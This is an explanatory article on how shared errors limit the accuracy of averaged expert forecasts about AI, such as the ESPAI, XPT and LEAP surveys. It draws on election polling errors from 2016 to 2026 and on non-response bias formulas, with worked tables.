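# Correlated errors in expert surveys and forecasts about AI risk

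## How averaging treats individual and shared errors

Correlated errors are mistakes that several people make on the same question and in the same direction. An average of many opinions is usually more accurate than a single one because some people guess too high and others too low, so their mistakes partly cancel. A mistake that everyone makes doesn't cancel, so it remains in the average at full size. This has happened many times in election polling, where each result reveals how far the polls were off together.

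Researchers also average opinions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), such as when machines will match people at every task or how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Most of these questions have no answer yet, so nobody can check the forecasts against outcomes to see what the experts got wrong as a group. But some conclusions follow from the arithmetic of averaging alone, including how much a larger sample can help.

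Three projects collect such opinions on a large scale. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks researchers who have recently published in leading AI venues when AI will reach various milestones and how good or bad the results will be. It ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 738 respondents for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023, when the survey covered six venues instead of two.

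The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams and the institute count 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate on short-run questions in earlier tournaments. The organizers rewarded participants for persuading each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not change either group's views much. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong ...?* that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved so far.

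The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The panel now also covers catastrophic risk. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

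### The variance of an average

Suppose $n$ people estimate a quantity whose true value is $T$. Write the estimate of person $i$ as

$$x_i = T + b + e_i.$$

Here $b$ is the shared error, the part of the error on this question that all the estimates have in common. The individual error $e_i$ is the rest, which differs from one person to the next. Assume for now that the individual errors average zero and have no connection with each other or with $b$. The average of the estimates is then

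$$\bar{x} = T + b + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}.$$

The last term shrinks as more people answer, but $b$ stays the same. If every respondent extrapolates from the same misleading chart and gives a date fifteen years too late, the average of ten thousand responses is still about fifteen years too late. Murphy and colleagues note that the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds assumes independent and unbiased judgments, which in this notation means unrelated $e_i$ and a $b$ of zero.

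On any one question $b$ is a single fixed number. To talk about its typical size one has to imagine a long list of questions, with a different $b$ on each. Let $b$ average zero over the list and have variance $B$, and let each individual error have variance $E$. One person's error then has variance $s^2 = B + E$. Two people's errors have only $b$ in common, so their covariance is $B$, and their error correlation is $r = B/s^2$. It is 0 when there is no shared error and 1 when there is nothing else. Averaging divides $E$ by $n$ and leaves $B$ alone:

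$$\text{Var}(\bar{x} - T) = B + \frac{E}{n} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

However large $n$ becomes, this never falls below $r s^2$.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of AI forecasting agents. It splits each agent's error into a public part, from documents that all the agents read, and a private part, from documents that only that agent reads. When the two parts have equal weight and equal variance, the error correlation is 0.5, and the error variance of the average can't fall below half that of a single agent, however many agents there are. When all the agents read exactly the same documents, the correlation in the paper's model is 1 and averaging gains nothing. Even when agents read different documents, their private errors can be correlated, and the paper also works through the case where this happens because the agents run on the same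 underlying AI model.

A low measured $r$ is compatible with a large shared error if that error is much the same on every question. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same formula for panels of judges but separates a bias that every judge holds from one that varies from panel to panel. Only the varying bias enters $r$. If experts put every milestone exactly ten years too late, an ordinary correlation between their errors misses that bias because it is constant. Its square must be added to the variance above to give the expected squared error.

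### The effective number of opinions

An average of $m$ independent estimates has error variance $s^2/m$. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated average and solving for $m$ gives the effective number, the count of independent estimates that would do as well as the correlated ones at hand:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this sort and describes the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". In an extreme case given by Arbuzov, twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging their scores reduces the random noise to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel looks far more precise than a single judge but is almost as biased.

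AI researchers are unlikely to be that much alike, but even a tiny $r$ greatly reduces the effective size of a large sample. The 2023 ESPAI had 2,778 respondents. At $r = 0.05$ the denominator is $1 + 2{,}777 \times 0.05 = 139.85$, so the effective number is about 20. At $r = 0.01$ it is about 97. The table gives the same calculation for the other groups. These correlations are illustrative, and estimating the real ones is a separate, harder task.

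| Group | Respondents | Effective number at r = 0.01 | at r = 0.05 | at r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, all participants | 169 | 63.1 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| LEAP, experts | 339 | 77.4 | 18.9 | 4.9 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 88.2 | 19.5 | 5.0 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 96.6 | 19.9 | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.05 has little effect on the average of two opinions, which together are as informative as 1.9 independent ones. The effect is much larger in a survey of 2,778 people because they form about 3.9 million pairs, and each pair adds a little covariance to the average. At $r = 0.05$, the true standard error of the 2023 average would be nearly twelve times the one calculated by assuming independence. If some pairs are more alike than others, the average covariance over all pairs replaces $B$ and sets the floor.

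Under the same arithmetic, small samples do better than one might expect. Most ESPAI questions went to only some of the respondents, and each task milestone received about 250 estimates. At $r = 0.05$, 250 estimates have an effective number of 18.6, about one less than the full sample would have. Reducing the correlation to 0.04 would raise that number to 22.8, higher than eleven times as many estimates would reach at 0.05. Recruiting people who are wrong in different ways can therefore help. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows this in a more general model, where members differ in skill and bias. In that model, the best person to add to a crowd is the one most different from the rest, sometimes even if that person is less skilled.

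### The spread of the estimates and the error of their average

For a question with a known outcome there is also an exact identity, which holds for any set of numbers, correlated or not:

$$(\bar{x} - T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. This follows from writing each error $x_i - T$ as $(x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - T)$, squaring it and averaging over all the estimates. The cross term drops out because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

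Suppose three experts estimate that AI will reach a milestone in 2040, 2050 and 2060, and it does so in 2027. Their estimates are 13, 23 and 33 years too late, so the squared errors are 169, 529 and 1,089, which average 595.7. The estimates are 10, 0 and 10 years from their mean of 2050, and the average of those squared distances, the spread, is 66.7. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error leaves 529, the square of the 23 years by which the mean estimate missed.

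Since the spread can't be negative, the average is never worse, by this measure, than its members are on average, but it can still be badly wrong. In the example, the average beats the typical expert and is still 23 years off, ten years worse than the expert who said 2040. Davis-Stober and colleagues found something similar in real data when they reanalysed an experiment on sports betting. The crowd did better than individual bettors, even though the bettors' predictions were biased and the crowd was not particularly accurate.

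Despite the minus sign, a more diverse crowd is not necessarily more accurate, because the average squared error usually changes as the spread grows. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and found that a wider spread of estimates went with a larger error of the average. They also built artificial crowds of unbiased forecasters, which beat most of their members in practically every forecast, whereas the real crowds had only a moderate advantage.

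It would be just as wrong to take a narrow spread as a sign of accuracy. If the three experts had said 2049, 2050 and 2051, their average would still have missed by 23 years. If the milestone had arrived in 2050, the original three forecasts would have had the same spread, but their average would have been exactly right. This is because adding the same $b$ to every estimate in the first equation leaves the distances between them unchanged. We can therefore use a survey's answers to a question to estimate the size of the individual errors, but we can't estimate the shared error from those answers alone.

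### Disagreement, the average opinion and the world

Reports on expert surveys show several kinds of range that look much alike on a chart. Disagreement among experts is the spread of their answers, and it doesn't shrink when more of them reply. A confidence interval around the average opinion describes how far the sample's average might be from the average of everyone the survey could have reached. It does shrink as more experts reply, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Uncertainty about the world is how far the average opinion might be from the truth, and it includes the error that experts share.

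Uncertainty about the actual date of a milestone can be much larger than uncertainty about the average opinion. Suppose that 2,778 answers about the date have a standard deviation of 30 years. The usual 95% interval for the average opinion then extends about 1.1 years either side. If the answers share an error with a standard deviation of 10 years, the interval for the actual date extends almost 20 years either side, and recruiting another ten thousand respondents would not noticeably narrow it.

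In Grace and colleagues' chart of forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence", their term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 95% band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. They warn that the larger sample made them more certain of the average respondent's view, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. The date by which the combined forecast gave such machines a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2022 band was a range for what researchers thought on average in 2022, not for when the machines would arrive or what researchers would think a year later.

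The XPT led to the same confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. A reader commented that the 95% intervals looked quite narrow, with an upper bound only twice the lower one for superforecasters and three times the lower one for domain experts. Another replied that the intervals are for each group's median forecast and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Intervals that narrow around 1% and 6% can hardly overlap, although both groups were forecasting the same event. Both intervals can be right about what each group believes, but at least one would have to be wrong if they were read as ranges for the risk itself.

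LEAP asks people for ranges as well as best guesses, and its report gives disagreement and individual uncertainty as separate figures. The median expert predicts that generative AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. The middle half of the experts' best guesses runs from 9% to 30%, which measures disagreement. The typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, is 9% to 28%, which measures individual uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues caution against reading this range as a typical confidence interval. They also pool all the experts' ranges into one distribution, whose middle half runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, and attribute 53% of its variance to uncertainty within experts and 47% to disagreement between them. Across all the questions that asked for ranges, the split is about even, 49% to 51%.

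The pooled distribution comes closest to showing uncertainty about the world, because it includes the uncertainty the experts reported. But it accounts for shared error only as far as the experts did when they set their ranges. One possible source of shared error in this question is the historical baseline the survey showed respondents, 2% of work hours, which came from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the LEAP team now uses the midpoint, 4.1%, as the baseline. The lower figure may have pulled the forecasts down. If it did, it affected everyone who answered, and a forecast of 18% that should have been 25% would look just as certain.

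## Shared error in election polls

Election polls offer the clearest measurements of shared error. In the last weeks of a campaign, many organizations estimate the same number, which the vote count soon reveals. Because elections recur, researchers can use several hundred of them to determine how large the shared error usually is and whether it favours one side.

### Separating the shared part of a poll's error

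Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) made the standard measurement of shared polling error in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*. They collected 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level campaigns for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. For each poll, they took the Republican's share of two-party support and subtracted the share the Republican won in the election.

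The polls' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 3.5 percentage points. A poll of 800 people usually has a published margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points, but that margin is a 95% interval, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.8 points. The polls were therefore about twice as far off as their published margins implied.

To find out how much of this error the polls of one election had in common, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted the following model. Poll $i$ in election $r$ reports a Republican share $y_i$, drawn from a normal distribution:

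$$y_i \sim N(p_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

$$\text{logit}(p_i) = \text{logit}(v_r) + \alpha_r + \beta_r t_i$$

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i} + \tau_r^2$$

Here $v_r$ is the actual result and $\text{logit}(p)$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which keeps the shares between 0 and 1. The term $\alpha_r$ shifts every poll of the election in the same direction, so it represents the shared error $b$. The term $\beta_r t_i$ lets that shift grow or shrink with the time left before the vote. In the variance, $p_i(1-p_i)/n_i$ is the sampling variance for a random sample of $n_i$ people. The excess variance $\tau_r^2$ covers everything else that makes polls of one race differ, such as each firm's methods.

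Some races had only a few polls, and the average of a few polls will miss by chance even if they have no shared error. The model deals with this by assuming that the $\alpha_r$ of all the elections come from one common distribution, which pulls poorly supported estimates toward the rest. As a check, the researchers simulated perfectly random polls of the same races. The model found an average shared error of 0.2 points in the simulated polls, where the right answer was zero. In the real polls it found much more:

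| Office | Typical error of one poll | Typical error expected from random sampling | Average size of the shared error | Share of 95% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 73% |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 74% |
| President (by state) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 88% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the errors of two polls of the same race. If shared errors follow a normal distribution, an average size of 2.1 points means a standard deviation of about 2.6 and a variance of 6.9. The total error variance of a Senate poll is 3.7 squared, or 13.7. About half of it is shared, so $r$ is about 0.5, and averaging any number of Senate polls reduces error no more than averaging about two independent polls would. For presidential polls, $r$ is about 0.36 and the limit is just under three independent polls.

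Over the whole period, the errors averaged out to about zero, favouring neither party, but the polls in a typical Senate race were still biased by a couple of points.

Pollsters who work separately can make the same mistake, according to Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, because they use similar methods and miss the same hard-to-reach people. They use similar questions to work out who will vote, so unexpected turnout skews all their results. They also make similar corrections for non-response, most of which ignore that a trailing candidate's supporters answer polls less often. When a state's presidential polls leaned too far one way, its Senate polls tended to do the same, with a correlation of 0.50. The average size of the shared error showed no consistent trend over the years, even though response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012.

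Some of this apparent error may come from voters changing their minds. The 2018 model allows the gap between polls and result to change only linearly over time. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, instead let preferences drift from day to day in a random walk that ends at the known result. They conclude that the earlier method overstated shared errors by about 10% in presidential races and 25% in Senate races. Their estimates also depend less on how many weeks of polls are included. Changing that number reversed which candidate the polls were estimated to have favoured in 30% of presidential contests under the 2018 model, compared with 17% under theirs. They still find shared error, with polls overstating the Democrats' share by about two points in 2016 and 2020.

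In the comments on *Survey Statistics*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a reader objected to the rule of thumb that real error is twice the stated margin. The reader argued that bias doesn't change with sample size, so no fixed multiple can be right. One of the 2018 paper's authors agreed that the rule was convenient as a summary but problematic as a general rule. In the same thread, another researcher described a successor study of 6,375 polls in 318 Senate elections, which found that errors had become smaller but more uniform. If that continues, individual polls will become more accurate, but averaging them will help less.

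### American polls from 2016 to 2024

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for survey researchers, appoints a task force to examine the polls after each presidential election. The task force measures error in the margin between the two candidates. Moving one point of vote share from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points, so these errors are about twice as large as the same errors measured in vote share.

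The figures below come from *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) and cover polls from the last two weeks of each campaign. A plus sign means the polls were too favourable to the Democrat.

| Year | Average miss of a single national poll | Miss of the average national poll | Average miss of a single state poll | Average lean of the state polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
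| 2000 | 3.9 | −3.3 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | +1.4 | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| 2008 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 | 3.2 | −1.9 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | +1.0 | 5.7 | +3.3 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | +3.7 | 4.8 | +4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | +2.5 | 3.0 | +2.6 |

In 2008, individual national polls missed by 2.2 points, but their average missed by only 0.1 because their errors almost completely cancelled. In 2024, individual polls missed by 2.6 points and their average by 2.5. Almost all of them must have erred in the same direction, so averaging barely reduced the error. Yet 2024 was a good year for the polls by AAPOR's standards, and state polls had their smallest average miss in a presidential year since 1944.

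The 2016 election damaged polling's reputation. The national polls were close to the result, but state polls were biased toward Hillary Clinton by 3.3 points on average. Good Authority's *Which 2020 election polls were most and least accurate* lists the explanations that analysts offered: pollsters hadn't corrected for the many college graduates in their samples, who favoured Clinton; some Trump supporters may have hidden their choice; some voters decided late; and Republican turnout rose. Pollsters could address the first problem, and AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy* notes that they became much more likely to weight by education after 2016, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample has the right mix of education levels.

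The error was larger in 2020. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found that national polls were too favourable to Joe Biden by 3.9 points and state polls by 4.3. (The figures in the table are slightly lower because the later task force used a larger collection of polls.) The national error was the largest since 1980, when polls overestimated Jimmy Carter by 6 points (*Pre-election polls in 2020 had the largest errors in 40 years*, 2021). Polls in races for senator and governor were too favourable to Democrats by 6.0 points. Every method of finding and interviewing people produced an error in the same direction.

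Clinton and colleagues could rule out most of the popular explanations for the polling error. Of the 317 late state polls that disclosed their adjustments, 92% adjusted for education, so the error wasn't simply a repeat of the 2016 failure to do so. Voters who decided in the last week split evenly between the candidates. Supporters of both candidates were equally likely to vote after saying they would. If respondents had been shy about supporting Trump, the error should have been smaller in races without him, but it was larger.

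The task force concluded that the remaining explanation, non-response, caused at least some of the error, but it couldn't say exactly how. Polls may have reached too few Republicans, or the Republicans they reached may have been less loyal to Trump than those who didn't answer. In the second case, a poll can contain the right number of Republicans and still be wrong, because weighting by party treats those who answered as typical of those who didn't. Nobody knew how the non-respondents voted, so even a large archive of polls and four years of errors in one direction weren't enough to identify the cause.

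In 2024 the polls overstated Democratic support by less, but they did so for the third presidential election in a row, which is rare in a record going back to the 1930s. Pasek and colleagues trace the error to three groups: Republicans in strongly Republican areas, who were under-represented even compared with their Democratic neighbours; Hispanic voters, whose support for Democrats the polls overstated; and people who hadn't voted in 2020, who leaned Republican and turned out in larger numbers than pollsters assumed. Most pollsters expected an electorate much like that of 2020.

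### Herding and close agreement

The 2024 polls also agreed unusually closely. Within battleground states, the margins had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Random samples of 1,000 people would produce about 3.2. Observers suspected herding, in which pollsters adjust their results, or withhold unusual ones, to match what others have published.

Herding makes polls look more precise without making them more accurate. If every pollster moves halfway toward the average, the average stays the same and the spread falls by half. Herding does more harm when later pollsters copy earlier ones, because all the polls then share the random errors of the first few.

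The final polls before Britain's 2015 general election put Labour and the Conservatives about level, but the Conservatives won by almost seven points. The polling industry commissioned an inquiry under Patrick Sturgis, which reported in 2016 that the main cause was unrepresentative samples, with too many Labour voters and too few Conservatives. The inquiry also found that the polls' estimates of the gap between the parties varied less than expected given their sample sizes. It couldn't rule out that herding had contributed, though it didn't allege malpractice. Herding can happen without dishonesty, because pollsters may recheck their weighting only when a result looks strange.

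Pasek and colleagues tested for herding in the 2024 American polls. They measured how far each poll was from the average of other polls in the week before its release, and from the average in the week after. A pollster who copies others should publish results closer to the earlier average. Only one firm showed this pattern, and across all firms the two distances were statistically indistinguishable. Older American polls also show little sign of herding. In an earlier draft of their paper, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls of the same race varied more than random sampling would predict, so any herding was weaker than the differences between firms' methods.

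The better explanation for 2024 is that pollsters had come to use similar methods. Many weighted their samples to match how people had voted in 2020. Since most people vote the same way twice, matching the past vote removes much of the random variation between samples. The task force tested this on raw data shared by pollsters. Before any weighting, the samples favoured Democrats by 8.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.6. Demographic weighting cut the standard deviation almost in half, to 4.0, but reduced the average error only to 5.5. Adding weighting by 2020 vote reduced the average error to 3.4 and left the standard deviation about the same.

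Polls can agree closely even if no pollster has looked at another's results. Pasek and colleagues warned that similar methods can amplify shared blind spots if most polling firms rely on the same assumptions about turnout.

### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, in the November 2026 midterms, the polls missed in the opposite direction. Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). Democrats did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. National House polls gave them a lead of about 9 points, and they were on course to win by about 14. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) compared polling averages with results in 27 races for senator and governor and also found that the polls had the right direction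 but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

*Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares the final polls of five national organizations in six close Senate races. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) describes two other contests, the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race, in which the polling average had the wrong candidate ahead.

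Morris blames the models pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote. In a poll Morris helped run, the people who said they would definitely vote had favoured Kamala Harris by 5.2 points in 2024. Voters in 2026 had favoured her by about 5, so the sample's political makeup looked right. The polls that relied most on people's past voting history seem to have done worst. Keeter adds that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to take part in polls, which makes a shortage of Democratic respondents a less likely cause. But Morris's figure for 2026 voters also comes from a survey, and the comparison would miss former Trump voters who switched parties and avoided pollsters.

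Pollsters had spent years trying to account for Republicans missing from their samples. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Neal Rothschild, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or past vote, and raises the possibility that these corrections helped cause the new error. This is still only a suspicion, since the first assessments appeared within three weeks of the vote. But it fits Morris's account that a poll built around the 2024 electorate will understate support for Democrats when many Trump voters stay home.

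### From polls to a chance of winning

Shared error does more damage when forecasters combine many races into one probability. On the eve of the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71% chance of winning, the *New York Times* 85%, the *Huffington Post* 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. They used nearly the same polls, and much of the difference came from how large an error they thought state polls might share.

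Suppose a candidate leads the polling average by 3 points in each of three states and needs to carry only one of them to win the election. The error in each average is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. She loses a state if the error against her is more than 0.75 standard deviations, which has a 22.7% chance of happening. If the errors are independent, her chance of losing all three states is 0.227 cubed, or about 1%, so her chance of winning the election is about 99%. If the error is exactly the same in all three states, she wins or loses them together, and her chance of winning the election is only 77%.

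| Error correlation between states | Chance of losing all three | Chance of winning the election |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 23% | 77% |

Every row uses the same polls. In the actual election, Trump beat the national forecasts by only about 2 points, but he won nearly all the key swing states, including Florida, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

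Assuming that errors are independent can also understate the leader's chances. If she needed to win all three states, she would have a 46% chance with independent errors and a 77% chance with identical errors. The assumption understates the probability of any outcome that needs several errors in the same direction, and overstates the probability of any outcome that needs only one error among several.

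A forecast that allows for correlation can still be overconfident if its model makes the shared error too small. With identical errors in the three states, reducing their standard deviation from 4 points to 2 raises the candidate's chance from 77% to 93%. Something like this may have happened in 2020 to the forecast in *The Economist*, which gave Biden a 97% chance of winning. Andrew Gelman, who helped build the forecast and co-wrote the 2018 study of poll errors, describes the model in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* (2021). It included errors common to all pollsters and let the polls be wrong about Biden's support by roughly 3 points either way. It predicted that he would get between 51.5% and 57.3% of the popular vote.

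Biden won with about 52%, which was inside the forecast range but near the bottom. Gelman writes that an error this large was at the high end of what the team had expected. In Michigan and Wisconsin, the forecast was 54% and the result was 51%. One election can't show that a 97% chance of winning was too high, especially since Biden won, but the result suggests that the allowance for shared error was somewhat too small.

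During the campaign, betting markets implied a 60% to 70% chance that Biden would win, while forecasts based on polls put it at 80% or 90%. Gelman attributes part of the gap to hopeful bettors in a small, sluggish market. The rest could reflect risks the model left out, such as a Republican advantage in turnout or legal fights over mail ballots. Forecasters can estimate the size of past polling errors from data, but they can allow for a new kind of error only if they think of it first.

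### What carries over to forecasts about AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI forecasts, and so do some of the causes of shared error. Researchers who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and respondents may all rely on the same assumption about the future, as pollsters did about turnout. But the correlation of 0.5 between Senate polls would be a poor guess for the correlation between two AI researchers' errors. A poll averages the answers of hundreds of people, so most of their individual errors have already cancelled out. The equivalent of a poll is a whole survey of experts, and there are only a handful of those.

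Election polling is also easier than forecasting AI risk, because pollsters ask people what they themselves intend to do, usually within weeks. If a pollster could question every voter on the day before an election and get honest answers, the result would be very nearly right. Even a perfect survey of every AI researcher would still include the errors in what the researchers believe.

The biggest difference between election polls and forecasts about AI risk is how many can be checked against outcomes. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues had 608 elections with known results, while the XPT has 38 resolved questions, and none of its forecasts for 2100 will resolve for decades. Pollsters learned the importance of weighting by education from their errors in 2016, and the limits of that fix from their errors in 2020. People who estimate the chance of human extinction get no such correction. Even with frequent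 correction, the polls' bias changed direction between 2024 and 2026, so the size of polling errors has been easier to learn than their direction.

A short record also makes it hard to tell a skilled forecaster from one whose usual lean happened to match the outcome. In 2024, Republican-affiliated polling firms were slightly more accurate than others. Pasek and colleagues suspect that these firms publish numbers friendlier to Republicans in most elections, which helps when the average poll overstates Democratic support. They found no such advantage in 2022. Similarly, a forecaster who always expects fast progress in AI will look best after a few years of fast progress. Testing whether that forecaster knew more would require some questions on which progress was slower than most people expected.

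Changes between polls may be more reliable than the level of support in any one poll. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels when one poll is subtracted from another, so polls can track a candidate's rise or fall even when they are wrong about the candidate's level of support. Similarly, the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI forecasts for high-level machine intelligence could measure changing opinion better than either forecast predicts when such machines will arrive. This only works if the bias stayed the same, and it may not have, because the 2023 survey drew its respondents from more venues.

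## Non-response in surveys of AI researchers

Only 15% of the researchers invited to take the 2023 ESPAI answered it. The results will have non-response bias if those who answered hold different views from those who didn't. Like other shared errors, this bias doesn't average out. The low response rate does no harm if people decided whether to answer for reasons unrelated to their views, because those who replied are then much like a random sample of everyone invited. In election polls, shared error didn't grow as response rates fell, which is some reassurance.

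### How large the bias can be

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this error. Take a population in which a share $f$ of people answer. Let $G$ be the answer each person would give, and let $R$ be 1 for those who answer and 0 for everyone else. The average among those who answer is the population average of $R \times G$ divided by the population average of $R$, which is $f$. Subtracting the true population average of $G$ leaves

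$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R, G)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Since $R$ is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and $\rho$ is the response correlation, which is the correlation between whether a person answers the survey and the answer they would give. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The formula holds however people come to take part, as long as the recorded answers match what they really think.

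Suppose 40% of invited researchers hold some view, 15% of all those invited answer, and the response correlation is 0.05. The middle factor is 2.38 and $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6}$, or 0.49. The error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.49 = 0.058, so the survey's estimate will be about 46% instead of 40%. In this example, a correlation as small as 0.05 means that 17.2% of those who hold the view answer, compared with 13.5% of the others.

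Meng also works out how large a random sample would be equally accurate. For all but tiny populations the answer is very close to

$$\frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2},$$

which in this example is 0.176 × 400, or about 71. The survey's 2,778 answers are worth about 71 random ones. The number of answers doesn't appear in this formula, so inviting ten times as many people would leave the figure at 71 if the response rate and the response correlation stayed the same. This loss comes on top of any error in the researchers' own beliefs.

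The formula also implies that small professions are easier to survey accurately, because a survey can reach a larger share of their members. Meng estimates a response correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large 2016 election survey. In a sample of 1% of eligible American voters, or 2.3 million people, that correlation would shift the result by about 2.5 points and make the sample no more accurate than a random sample of 400. If 15% of the population answered, the same correlation would shift the result by about 0.6 points. AI researchers are few enough that a survey team can write to nearly all of those who publish at the main venues.

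Researchers cannot estimate the response correlation from the answers alone, because the answers come only from people who responded. Meng could estimate it for 2016 because the election result showed how people had voted. No similar count exists of what all AI researchers think, so evidence about the bias has to come from elsewhere.

### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) also measured this kind of error, by comparing survey estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with vaccination records. By May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week, overstated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000, overstated it by 14. A random sample of about nine people would typically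 be off by 17 points.

The Delphi-Facebook sample was about 0.1% of American adults, so by Meng's formula a correlation of only about 0.01 between vaccination and response is enough to produce a 17-point error. Even that small correlation means vaccinated adults were roughly twice as likely as others to be in the sample. In the AI example, a correlation of 0.05 at a 15% response rate means people who held the view were only 1.27 times as likely as others to answer, which is a fairly mild assumption.

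Smaller surveys that recruited people more carefully were more accurate. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding* notes that a much smaller Axios-Ipsos survey overstated American vaccine uptake by only 5%. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

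### Response rates in the AI surveys

The 2016 ESPAI had 352 respondents, 21% of those invited, and the 2022 ESPAI had a response rate of 17%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, in which 524 (20%) of the 2,652 authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences responded. The largest survey, by a team at University College London (UCL), questioned more than 4,000 researchers. Its response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the ESPAI's methods published in October 2025 by Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI.

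The table shows the results of applying Meng's formula to each survey, with an assumed true share of 40% and an assumed response correlation of 0.05. That correlation may be too high or too low for any of the surveys.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Error in points | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21% | 4.8 | 106 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 4.9 | 100 |
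| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5.4 | 82 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5.8 | 71 |
| UCL | over 4,000 | 4% | 12.0 | 17 |

If the response correlation were the same in every survey, the largest survey would be the least accurate and the smallest would be the most accurate. The correlation probably differs, since the surveys recruited people in different ways, but this result is still a good reason not to rank the surveys' accuracy by their size.

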